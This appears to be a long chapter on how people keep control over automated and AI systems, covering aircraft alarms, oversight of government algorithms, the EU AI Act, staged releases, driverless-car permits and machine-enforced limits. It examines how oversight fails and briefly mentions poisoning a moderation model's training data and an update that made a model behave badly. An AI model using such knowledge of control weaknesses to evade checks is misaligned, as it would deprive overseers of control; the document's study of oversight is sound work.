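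Several simultaneous alarms can make crews much more likely to respond too late. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a crew has 20 seconds to correct a fault, and that with a single alarm crews take 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the times follow a normal distribution, about 2 percent of crews are too late. If further alarms add 7 seconds while the pilots work out which one to deal with first, about 40 percent are too late. An engineer who tests pilots with only one alarm will conclude that they can respond in time, but the same pilots may fail in the cockpit when several alarms sound.

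The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Under the first two, the FAA should make sure that Boeing reconsiders every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately, taking into account all the alarms and indications they might face. Boeing should also change the design, procedures or training where necessary, so that less harm results if pilots respond differently than it assumed (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The NTSB also recommended similar reassessments for other large aircraft, better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure matters most.

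Boeing's redesign of MCAS relied less on the pilots. Air101 (2019) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, told a congressional hearing that MCAS would take readings from both sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could not operate if the readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. He said it could also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Comparing the readings stops MCAS before any pilot has to notice a fault, and limiting it to one action gives pilots who are slow to react less to correct.

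Overestimating the operator, as Boeing did, would affect the other standards to different degrees. In the carmakers' sum, it can lower the rating of a fatal hazard by two levels, from D to B. The military table is less sensitive, because a catastrophic hazard requires level 1 checks whether or not a safeguard has time to intervene. Using severity alone would help only if engineers judge severity as though nobody will intervene. Boeing made its assumption about pilots in the hazard assessment, where engineers judge severity, so the assumption could have made the failure look less severe.

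### Hazards that nobody has listed

All these tables rate hazards that someone has already listed, such as "the steering pulls to one side". A general-purpose AI model might write code, answer medical questions and manage a firm's e-mail, and its developer can't list all its uses, let alone everything that could go wrong in each. Critics can therefore object that the method works for cars and aircraft but not for these models.

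The problem also exists outside AI. Van Eikema Hommes found that carmakers look for hazards partly through brainstorming and checklists, which depend on participants' experience and memory. Engineers using the military method work out what happens if each function of a system fails, but they need a complete list of functions first. Neither approach is good at finding missing requirements, and flawed requirements, rather than faulty code, cause most software accidents. Manheim and Homewood think engineers can't design adequate limits if the context keeps changing or nobody has restricted what the system may do, because control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, requires a known system.

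One reply is to start from the harm and leave its causes open. In *system theoretic process analysis*, engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, then go through each action the system can take and ask how it could lead to one. For an AI agent that can delete files, they would ask four questions:

- What if it fails to delete a file that the firm has to erase?
- What if it deletes a file that someone still needs?
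- What if it deletes a file too early, before the copy is complete?
- What if it stops halfway through?

The engineers don't need to know why the agent would do any of these things, so they can find hazards that don't come from a malfunction they could predict. For each hazard, they can then ask whether people would notice in time, whether stopping is safe and whether they could restore the file. Van Eikema Hommes considers the method promising, but it depends on how well the analysts know the field. It also needs a list of the agent's possible actions, which can't be complete if the agent can run any code.

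Car engineers have also begun to look for situations where a system causes harm even though nothing in it has broken. A report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied this approach to a car that steers itself on motorways, and covered "triggering events" as well as faults. The cruise control on the curved ramp is an example, because the radar works as designed but can't detect anything around the bend. These situations are easier to find for a car on a motorway than for a model that people can ask anything.

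Engineers can also give anything they don't know the worst rating, as Van Eikema Hommes recommends for missing data. They may be unable to predict how an agent will fail, but they can find out what it has access to. An agent that can only draft text for a person to read can do less damage than one with the password to a power station. Worst-case rating works well when people have narrowly restricted the system. Without such restrictions, nearly every general-purpose model gets the highest rating, and the table no longer distinguishes them.

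The list can also be incomplete at first. The Department of Defense requires its programmes to keep a register of hazards throughout a system's life. When accidents or users reveal a new hazard, someone with authority must formally accept the new risk. Like other ways of learning through use, this works much better for reversible harms than for catastrophes.

These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. If people can't say how a system might fail, they also can't show that an operator would catch the failure in time, so they have to answer no to the rule's first question. Unless they can show that any harm would be reversible, control then has to be exercised through the decision to deploy. The people making that decision also can't test for a failure nobody has thought of. Manheim and Homewood cite an argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that fully autonomous general systems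 should never exist. A less drastic course is to reduce what the system can reach until someone can fill in the table.

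## What makes a decision to deploy a real exercise of control?

The director of our benefits office has to decide whether a new program may reject claims by itself. She can sign the approval form whether she has studied the program for three months or only glanced at the vendor's brochure. Signing gives her control only if, were the program unsafe, she could have found that out and kept it from running.

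To exercise real control through the decision to deploy, the person making it needs evidence of how the program works in her own office, the power to refuse it, written operating limits, a named person who answers for the decision, and conditions for reopening that decision. Any of these can be missing even when the paperwork is complete.

### How a signed form can be empty

Even an impressive score in a vendor's test report may show the director little about how the program will perform in her own office. The vendor probably tested the program alone, but she will use it with her clerks, who can change the results a great deal. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, however experienced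 they were. A hospital that had tested the AI and its radiologists separately would have missed this effect.

The form may include an option to reject the system that nobody is free to choose. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The director is in a similar position if her ministry has already bought the program and given the clerks notice. She can ask whether the program will start on Monday even if she doesn't sign, which would mean that someone else has made the decision.

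Operating limits are often too vague to be effective. If the form permits the program "for suitable claims", the clerks have to work out which claims are suitable while the program is deciding them. The EDPS argues that a system needs safeguards to keep it from operating beyond its limitations, even when its operators know those limitations. In its example, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, which led to a fatal crash. Instead of permitting "suitable claims", the director could restrict the program to claimants with a single employer and have the software send everyone else to a clerk.

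If the form names only a committee, it may be hard to find anyone who answers for the decision, and blame then tends to fall on whoever used the system last. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, recounts how Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce a system that, by the chief's account, is wrong 96 percent of the time.

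Finally, if an approval doesn't say when it must be reconsidered, it stays in force until somebody complains. Waymo kept its confirmation requests as its fleet grew, until the San Francisco power cut showed that they no longer worked. The director could write into the approval that it lapses if the vendor changes the program, the number of claims doubles, or too many claimants win their appeals.

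### Green's case against relying on the clerk

Officials may sign a weak approval because they expect a person to check each result later. By the combined rule in the previous section, that expectation seems reasonable for benefits claims, because a clerk has time to read a claim, the claim can wait, and the office can later pay any money it wrongly refused. But Green argues that people often fail at such checks even when they have the time.

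A survey of 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms found that 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "OK". Rules about discretion and meaningful involvement require more, but they rest on the assumption that the clerk can tell good outputs from bad ones.

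Most of the research Green cites contradicts that assumption. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk assessment programs. When they do, they mostly detain people the program would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. People therefore make mistakes both when they accept outputs and when they override them.

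The usual ways of helping people oversee algorithms work less well than one would hope. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's predictions didn't help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more. Showing people how a model works made them worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the difficulty lies partly in the task itself, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

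A human check that doesn't work also weakens the earlier decision to deploy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the scores are useful only if they are allowed to change some sentences. In that case the court needed to ask whether they were accurate and fair enough to do so, and the promise of judicial discretion allowed it to avoid the question.

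Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights, which no amount of accuracy can excuse. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has done in rigorous, open tests relative to what is at stake:

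| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Our benefits office needs little discretion to check whether an income is below the legal threshold, but a lot to decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. It might use the program to check incomes but not to decide on exceptions.

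If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its justification and its plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. He models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

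### Objections to Green

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their risk program's errors, and Sterz and colleagues also found mixed results. Some offices may be able to oversee their algorithms, and Green's proposal allows for this because it only requires each agency to show that its own staff can.

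Oversight may also improve, though Green calls this an open empirical question. Like Sterz and colleagues, he sees promise in having people form their own opinion before seeing the system's output. He adds that even perfect checking would not justify every use. If a city shouldn't use facial recognition to track its residents at all, having officers catch every false match only makes the tracking harder to oppose.

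The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. If the director approves a program that gets 2.5 percent of 1,000 daily claims wrong, 25 people a day receive a wrong decision, and only someone who looks at their claims can help them. Green argues that the director may not rely on such checks until somebody has tested them, but he doesn't propose abolishing them.

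A more serious objection is that Green demands evidence about the clerks but provides little about the people who would approve the system. A councillor who reads a technical report may defer to the vendor just as a clerk defers to the program. Green describes the Cambridge procedure without showing that it leads to better decisions, and he admits that public participation in such matters remains an open challenge. Still, approvers have weeks where clerks have minutes, can order an experiment, and can see the error rate over thousands of claims, while a clerk sees one claim at a time. They are therefore better placed to find a systematic fault, though hardly to notice that one claimant's circumstances are unusual.

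### Can a decision made months ago count as human control?

Green notes that "meaningful human control" has gained wide support as a principle for autonomous weapons, although there is no consensus on what it means. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio, who also worked on the grid of times and layers, and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances.
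- **Tracing.** The system's actions trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither test requires anyone to be able to intervene while the system runs, so a decision made long before can pass both. The engineers who designed the fuel injector wanted the engine to run smoothly and cleanly, and years later the injector still adjusts each dose to achieve this. The engineers also understand what it does and can answer for it.

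The benefits program shows how an old decision can fail. In January, the director lets it reject claims that lack bank statements, because a missing statement usually means that the claimant hasn't finished the application. In June, a flood destroys the papers of 2,000 households. A clerk would see the flood as a reason to accept other proof of income, but the program keeps rejecting their claims. The program now fails the tracking test, although nobody has changed it.

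The director could not have foreseen the flood, but she could have limited the program to claims with complete papers and sent the rest to clerks, who would have taken the flood into account. Someone deciding in advance therefore doesn't need to anticipate every reason that might matter, but does need to keep the system away from cases where an unforeseen reason is likely to matter. This is much easier with a program that handles one type of claim than with an agent that does whatever its users ask.

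The program can fail the tracing test if the director retires in March and her successor doesn't know how it treats missing papers. The vendor's engineers do know, but they don't know what a rejected claim means for a family that is behind on its rent. Nobody then understands both the program and its effects, so when the office replaces the director, it also needs to name a new person on the form and brief them.

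The two tests don't settle how much understanding is enough, or whose reasons count if the finance ministry wants to save money and the claimants want to be paid quickly. Someone can understand a system thoroughly without having the power to stop it, so the director also needs the power to refuse, even if the program passes both tests.

### What the EU AI Act requires before and during use

The EU AI Act has separate duties for *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

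| Duty | Who has it | When people exercise control | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Before use | February 2025, with new prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Providers | Before sale | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | Before first use | 2 December 2027 |
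| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers, who must make it possible | During use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Deployers | During use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended EU AI Act gives the new dates for human oversight, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date for the new prohibitions.

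When lawmakers prohibit a use of AI, they refuse it on everybody's behalf. The new prohibitions cover AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They also cover systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore has to judge before release whether its safeguards are good enough.

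In a conformity assessment, the provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The European Union's Omnibus explains that a product with high-risk AI doesn't automatically need an outside body to take part in this assessment, and that a manufacturer can rely on harmonized standards where the product's own law allows this. The company that wants to sell the system may then be the one that decides whether it meets the requirements.

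The fundamental-rights assessment comes closest to what Green proposed. *Article 27* of the Act requires public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to carry one out before they first use most Annex III systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, what they will do if it does, and how people will oversee the system.

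Article 27 falls short of Green's proposal in two respects. Deployers have to describe their human oversight but not show that it works, and they have to notify an authority of the assessment's results but not wait for its approval. If something in the assessment changes later, they must update the information, but they don't have to decide again whether to use the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. Separate confirmation lets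 fewer false matches through. If two officers each wrongly confirm 30 percent of false matches and judge independently, 9 percent get past both, but if the second simply trusts the first, 30 percent do.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions. But our benefits office can suspend its system without leaving people unpaid only if it has kept a fallback.

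### Can Article 14 apply to a system nobody can supervise?

Griesel and Matschak wrote that the draft law left it unclear how an application built to save money by deciding autonomously could meet such intensive requirements. The final text doesn't clarify this.

A provider could argue that it can. Article 14 calls for measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and lets the provider build them into the system. The provider might say that built-in limits and a stop button are the right measures for a very fast system. It could add that the Commission's White Paper counted design limits as oversight, and that the Commission's expert group thought more testing could make up for less supervision.

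The article's wording mostly suggests otherwise. Proportionality affects which measures people need, but the first paragraph still requires that they can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The second paragraph directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including testing, so a provider can't reasonably claim that its tests have replaced that oversight.

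Whether people can effectively oversee a system in operation depends largely on what it does. If a program decides 1,000 claims a minute, nobody can read them all, but an overseer could notice within the hour that rejections have doubled, stop the program and have the office reopen the claims. That is probably effective oversight under Article 14. If an AI system controls a machine that can kill someone in a fifth of a second, the overseer can at best prevent a second death. On a plain reading of the article, the provider would have to slow the machine down, fence it off or otherwise give people time to act, and if it couldn't, the system would not comply, however well it had done in tests.

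That reading might seem to outlaw fuel injectors and airbags that use AI. The Act avoids the problem for now by leaving cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws. But those laws are supposed to include corresponding requirements eventually, and their drafters will then have to define oversight for a part that acts in milliseconds.

Article 14 isn't in application yet, so no court can have applied it. Nannini and colleagues report that European standards bodies aim to finish the delayed standards, including one on human oversight, by the end of 2026. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act and a code of practice. Until regulators say more, a provider can't satisfy Article 14 by having deployers appoint a nominal overseer, because the article requires effective oversight and someone who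 can't keep up with the system can't provide it.

### When tests and use come apart

The main weakness of prior approval is that the director has to judge the program by its test results, and it may perform differently on the office's own claims. Suppose the program gets 2 percent of claims wrong for people with steady wages and 12 percent for people with irregular incomes. The vendor tested it in a city where 5 percent of claimants had irregular incomes, and correctly measured an error rate of 2.5 percent. In our office, 40 percent of claimants have irregular incomes, so the same program will get 6 percent of claims wrong, or 60 a day instead of the 25 that the test result implied.

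The director could have discovered this by running the program on the office's own old claims, but she would still have learned little about rare errors. If the program makes no serious error in 3,000 test claims, she can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At 1,000 claims a day, the program could still make about one serious error a day.

Old claims also can't show how people will respond to the program. Claimants may learn which answers get a claim approved. Clerks may check less carefully once they are used to the program, so an experiment with them may not predict how they will work months later. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changed over time, which is why he wants agencies to keep monitoring the people as well as the algorithm.

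The system may change too. An update can make an approved model behave badly within days, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under the AI Act, a provider has to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This rule works well for a new version with a number and a release date. Nannini and colleagues find it much harder to decide what counts as a substantial modification for agents, which can accumulate memories and adjust their behaviour while they run. The legal scholars they review conclude that such systems fit poorly with the Act's assumption of a distinct product with a stable level of risk. Lawyers who review a new weapon before an army may use it face the same difficulty if the weapon continues to learn.

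Setting conditions for reopening the decision can narrow the gap, provided somebody measures whether they have occurred. The director could have clerks recheck 200 random decisions a week and suspend the program if they find ten or more errors. At the promised error rate of 2.5 percent, this would happen by chance in about 3 percent of weeks. If the rate rises to 6 percent, the clerks have about a 77 percent chance of finding at least ten errors in the first week, and about a 95 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the first two weeks. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but suspend the program more often when the error rate hasn't risen. The director should choose the threshold before the program starts, because later a backlog or the wish to defend a success could influence her choice.

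This kind of monitoring relies on counting errors after they happen, so it suits only reversible harm. If a single error could kill someone, the director would need to know beforehand that errors are extremely rare. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about 3 million realistic tests without a failure. If nobody can run that many, she should refuse to sign unless she has other evidence, such as a design that makes the error physically impossible.

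## Can permission be given in steps or within limits?

The director of our benefits office has options between approving the program once and for all and having a clerk check every decision. She can let it decide only 20 claims a day at first, have software block any decision outside agreed limits, approve certain updates in advance, or give permission for only six months. These are all forms of pre-deployment control, and each makes a mistaken approval less harmful by easing at least one of the three conditions.

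### How a software company releases an update

*Staged deployment* is release in steps of growing scope, each of which needs a new decision. Software companies often use it for new versions of their websites and apps. They call the first step a *canary release*, after the birds that miners once took underground to detect gas. A typical release has four steps:

1. The company installs the new version on a few servers and sends a small share of users there, say 1 percent. Everyone else keeps the old version.
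2. It compares the two groups. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook on running large online services, calls the users of the old version "the control", as in an experiment. If a network fault causes errors in both groups, the new version is probably not to blame.
3. It checks the difference against a threshold.
4. If the new version passes, the company moves more users to it and repeats the comparison. If not, it sends them back to the old version until it has fixed the fault, as *Canary Release* describes.

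Suppose the old version fails on 1 percent of requests, and the new one handles 10,000 requests in the first step. If the new version is just as good, it should fail about 100 times. If the company rolls back any version that fails more than 130 times, it will reject fewer than one in 500 versions that are as good as the old one, and catch about 95 percent of versions that fail on 1.5 percent of requests. Companies often let software compare the counts and roll back automatically, in which case people control the release by choosing the threshold.

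Staging mainly makes the reversibility condition easier to meet, because there are fewer people whose harm must be repaired. It also makes stopping safer until the company switches off the old servers, because it can move users back to the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, an online edition of the same chapter, adds that small releases take less effort to roll back than large ones.

### What a small stage can miss

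If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, this gives:

| Trial uses | Average number of failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |

A company that tries the new version 1,000 times will therefore usually see nothing wrong. If it then releases the version for a million uses, it can expect about 100 failures.

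A longer trial can detect the fault only by letting it cause failures. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the company has to accept an average of three. That is acceptable if a failure means a web page doesn't load, but not if it means someone dies.

A slow release reduces the number of failures that occur while people are responding to the first one, though it does not reduce the average number of uses before that first failure. Suppose the full service handles 100,000 requests a day, the new version fails about once in 10,000 requests, and the company needs a day to notice a failure and withdraw the new version. After a full release, about ten more failures will occur in that day. If only 1 percent of users have the new version, the average is 0.1.

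### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, a manufacturer has to prove itself at each step before it can sell rides in driverless cars. The testing rules of the California DMV, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set out the sequence:

| Step | Who can take over | Evidence for a car | Evidence for a heavy truck |
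|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the seat | Tests under controlled conditions that resemble the planned roads | The same |
| Testing without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| Deployment | Remote staff | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver |

At every step, the manufacturer also has to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The heavy-truck column is new. Mishra (2026) reported in April that the DMV had been working on rules to lift the state's restriction on driverless trucks.

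The table shows manufacturers giving up operational control as they gather evidence. The test driver can often prevent a crash in the first step, but nobody in the car can in the second, so the results of the first step have to justify removing the driver.

The mileage alone is weak evidence about rare crashes. A car that causes a serious crash once every 500,000 miles has about a 90 percent chance of completing its 50,000 driverless miles without one. A truck with the same crash rate has only a 37 percent chance of completing its 500,000 miles without one. The DMV therefore also asks about more frequent events. Before driverless testing, the manufacturer has to report crashes, braking events and failures of the driving system. Before driverless deployment, it has to report every time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. If braking events are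 100 times as common as serious crashes, the same car will have about ten in 50,000 miles. Braking events can give early warning of crashes if cars that brake more often also crash more often.

The DMV approves a deployment only if it is satisfied that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the rules don't define the term. Two officials could therefore reach different decisions from the same evidence.

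A deployment permit covers particular roads, areas, hours and conditions. The manufacturer must certify that its cars can't drive themselves anywhere else. It needs a new approval to add an area or type of road, operate at different hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. To get one, it has to update its safety case and usually drive another 25,000 test miles.

Fleet size is not on the list of changes that need a new approval, so a company can add cars of an approved model without one. This gap is surprising after the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's confirmation requests failed partly because the fleet had outgrown them. The DMV can still reduce a fleet after a problem has appeared.

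The rules address some of what went wrong in San Francisco. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that remote staff will answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. They also have two minutes after an emergency message to tell their cars to leave or avoid an area. This makes it safer to stop the cars, because firefighters can have a street cleared.

The steps can also go backwards. The DMV may restrict a company to fewer cars, a smaller area or shorter hours, or put a test driver or other support staff back in the car. The company regains its full permit by showing that it has corrected the problem. This lets a regulator act before the evidence is strong enough to justify shutting down the whole service.

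### Limits that a machine enforces

Operating limits are bounds on place, duration, tasks, permissions or scale that people set before a system runs. When a system is too fast for people to enforce its limits, a machine can enforce them. This eases the condition of time, because people can take weeks to choose a limit that the machine applies in a fraction of a second.

A *pre-trade limit* works this way in finance. Before an order reaches the exchange, software adds it to the positions the firm already holds and blocks it if the total would be too large. If an account has a limit of $2 million and holds $1.9 million in shares, the software blocks an order for another $150,000. Knight Capital had the limit but hadn't connected it to software that could block orders. The check doesn't assess whether an order makes sense, so a faulty program can still lose money through many bad trades that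 stay below the limit.

A *circuit breaker* halts trading when a price moves too far. For example, an exchange might halt trading in a share for ten minutes after its price falls 10 percent, which gives traders time to find out whether the company is in trouble or a program has gone wrong. Nobody has to understand the cause before the halt, so a circuit breaker can work against faults that nobody has foreseen. But a trader who pushes the price down by 3 percent to profit from other traders' programs won't trigger it.

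Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, contrasts such rules of thumb with limits that engineers can prove safe. His example of a provable limit is a model for self-driving cars by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. A car may drive as it likes provided that it stays far enough from the car in front to stop in time, however hard that car brakes. In simplified form, the gap must be at least

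*v × t + v² / 2b − v² / 2B*

Here both cars travel at speed *v*, the car behind takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *b*, and the car in front brakes at rate *B*. If both travel at 30 metres a second, and the car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the car in front brakes at 8, the gap must be 15 + 75 − 56 = 34 metres.

If all cars obey the model's rules, they provably never collide, whatever machine learning controls them. But the proof assumes that the model's numbers are right. A car whose worn brakes slow it at just 4 metres per second squared needs a gap of 71 metres but keeps only 34. Manheim says engineers can prove a limit safe only when they fully know how the system behaves, which is plausible for braking distances but not for a stock market.

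### Limits that people adjust

Manheim proposes a middle way, a *dynamic safety envelope*. People set limits on the system with the help of software that monitors the situation, and change them when the situation changes. They only need to keep up with changes in the system's surroundings, which are often much slower than its individual decisions.

Our AI agent might normally delete 20 files an hour, so the firm sets a limit of 50. When the firm closes its old accounts in January, a manager raises the limit to 500 for a week. The temporary increase allows useful work that the lower limit would have blocked, while keeping the stronger protection for the rest of the year.

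Manheim's example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from new messages. An attacker could send messages designed to teach it to ban innocent people. Software that detects sudden changes in the pattern of messages can stop the program until someone reviews the change, or keep the suspicious messages out of its training data. Reviewers can compare the change with other sources to see whether it is part of a broader shift or an attack. The envelope could also specify which accounts the program may never suspend without human review.

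The proposal depends on the software detecting the change, and an attacker who alters the messages slowly enough may stay below its threshold. People also have to agree on how cautious the limits should be. Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry consortium could set them rather than the company running the system, which would at least keep the company from loosening its own limits when business is good. He knew of no such system in 2018, and called the idea a stopgap that would make AI safer but not fully safe.

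### A simple controller in reserve

A system can enforce a limit on orders or deletions by blocking the next action, but a drone approaching an airport will keep flying if it does nothing. Engineers can handle this with *runtime assurance*, which adds a second controller simple enough for them to verify thoroughly. The complex controller, which may use machine learning, flies the drone as long as it stays well inside the permitted area. When the drone gets too near the boundary, a monitor hands control to the simple controller, which can only brake and hover or land.

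The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still stop the drone. The remaining distance must be more than

*v × t + v² / 2b*

where *v* is the drone's speed, *t* the time the switch takes and *b* the braking rate. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that needs half a second to switch and brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels 10 + 50 = 60 metres before it stops. If a tailwind reduces its braking rate to 2.5, it travels 90 metres, so a monitor set to switch at 60 would let it cross the boundary by 30. Engineers therefore have to choose the distance for the worst wind in which they allow the drone to fly.

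Runtime assurance helps with both the shortage of time to intervene and the difficulty of stopping safely, because the simple controller acts immediately and takes the drone to a safe state. But it will sometimes interrupt a flight that the complex controller would have handled well. It also depends on the sensors. If the drone's measured position is wrong by 100 metres, even a verified controller will stop it in the wrong place.

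The boundary must be something a machine can measure, such as speed, distance, money or the number of deleted files. A benefits office can't easily program a boundary around "unfair to a family in hardship", so it has to use a measurable substitute, such as whether a claim mentions children, and send every claim that does to a clerk.

### Approving updates in advance

Fixed permission works poorly for AI systems that are often improved. Requiring a new approval for every change takes time, while permitting all changes would make the original approval nearly meaningless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, can approve a range of changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

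According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device maker's plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under the U.S. Code, the maker can then introduce changes consistent with the plan without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and that most changes to the plan itself need a new submission.

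If our benefits office used such a plan, the vendor could retrain the program every month as long as the program got no more than 2.5 percent of a fixed set of test claims wrong. The vendor could not extend the program to hardship exceptions without asking the director again.

By law, the FDA can approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes. A maker that withdraws a bad update therefore still has a version that works, which makes the condition of safe stopping easier to meet. The FDA may also require the maker to meet performance requirements and notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

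Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from chest scans, is a recent example. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares its first version with an update that also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the update to meet the same targets as the original. It also specified in advance that the update could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original at detecting the disease or at ruling it out.

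In scans from 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the update detected 37 cases and the original 34. The update was also slightly better at ruling the disease out. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the update stayed within the margin. If doctors have no measurement of a patient's lung capacity, the program uses the original version.

The test has weaknesses. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who developed Fibresolve, tested the update on the same patients as the original. If a maker keeps choosing updates that do well on one set of patients, the program may end up working better for those patients than for others. The margin is also generous. The original detected 41 percent of cases, so a version that detected only 35 percent could still pass in a large enough study.

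The version the maker uses for comparison also matters. If each update may be up to ten points worse than the version before it, three updates that each lose five points would all pass, even though the program would end up 15 points worse than the original. Fibresolve's makers avoided this by comparing the update with the version the FDA had authorized.

These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 had one.

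### Permission that runs out

If an approval has an end date, the system stops unless somebody renews the approval, so the company has to show that the system is still safe instead of the regulator having to prove that it isn't. An end date makes the deployment easier to reverse, but it doesn't repair any harm the system has caused.

California issues both time-limited and open-ended permits for driverless cars. Testing permits expire after two years, and the manufacturer has to apply for renewal at least 60 days before that with a new description of its safety case. Deployment permits, which affect the most people, don't have to be renewed and stay valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the manufacturer gives them up. They may be open-ended because passengers and investors need a service they can count on, but a longer fixed term, such as five years, would also give them that.

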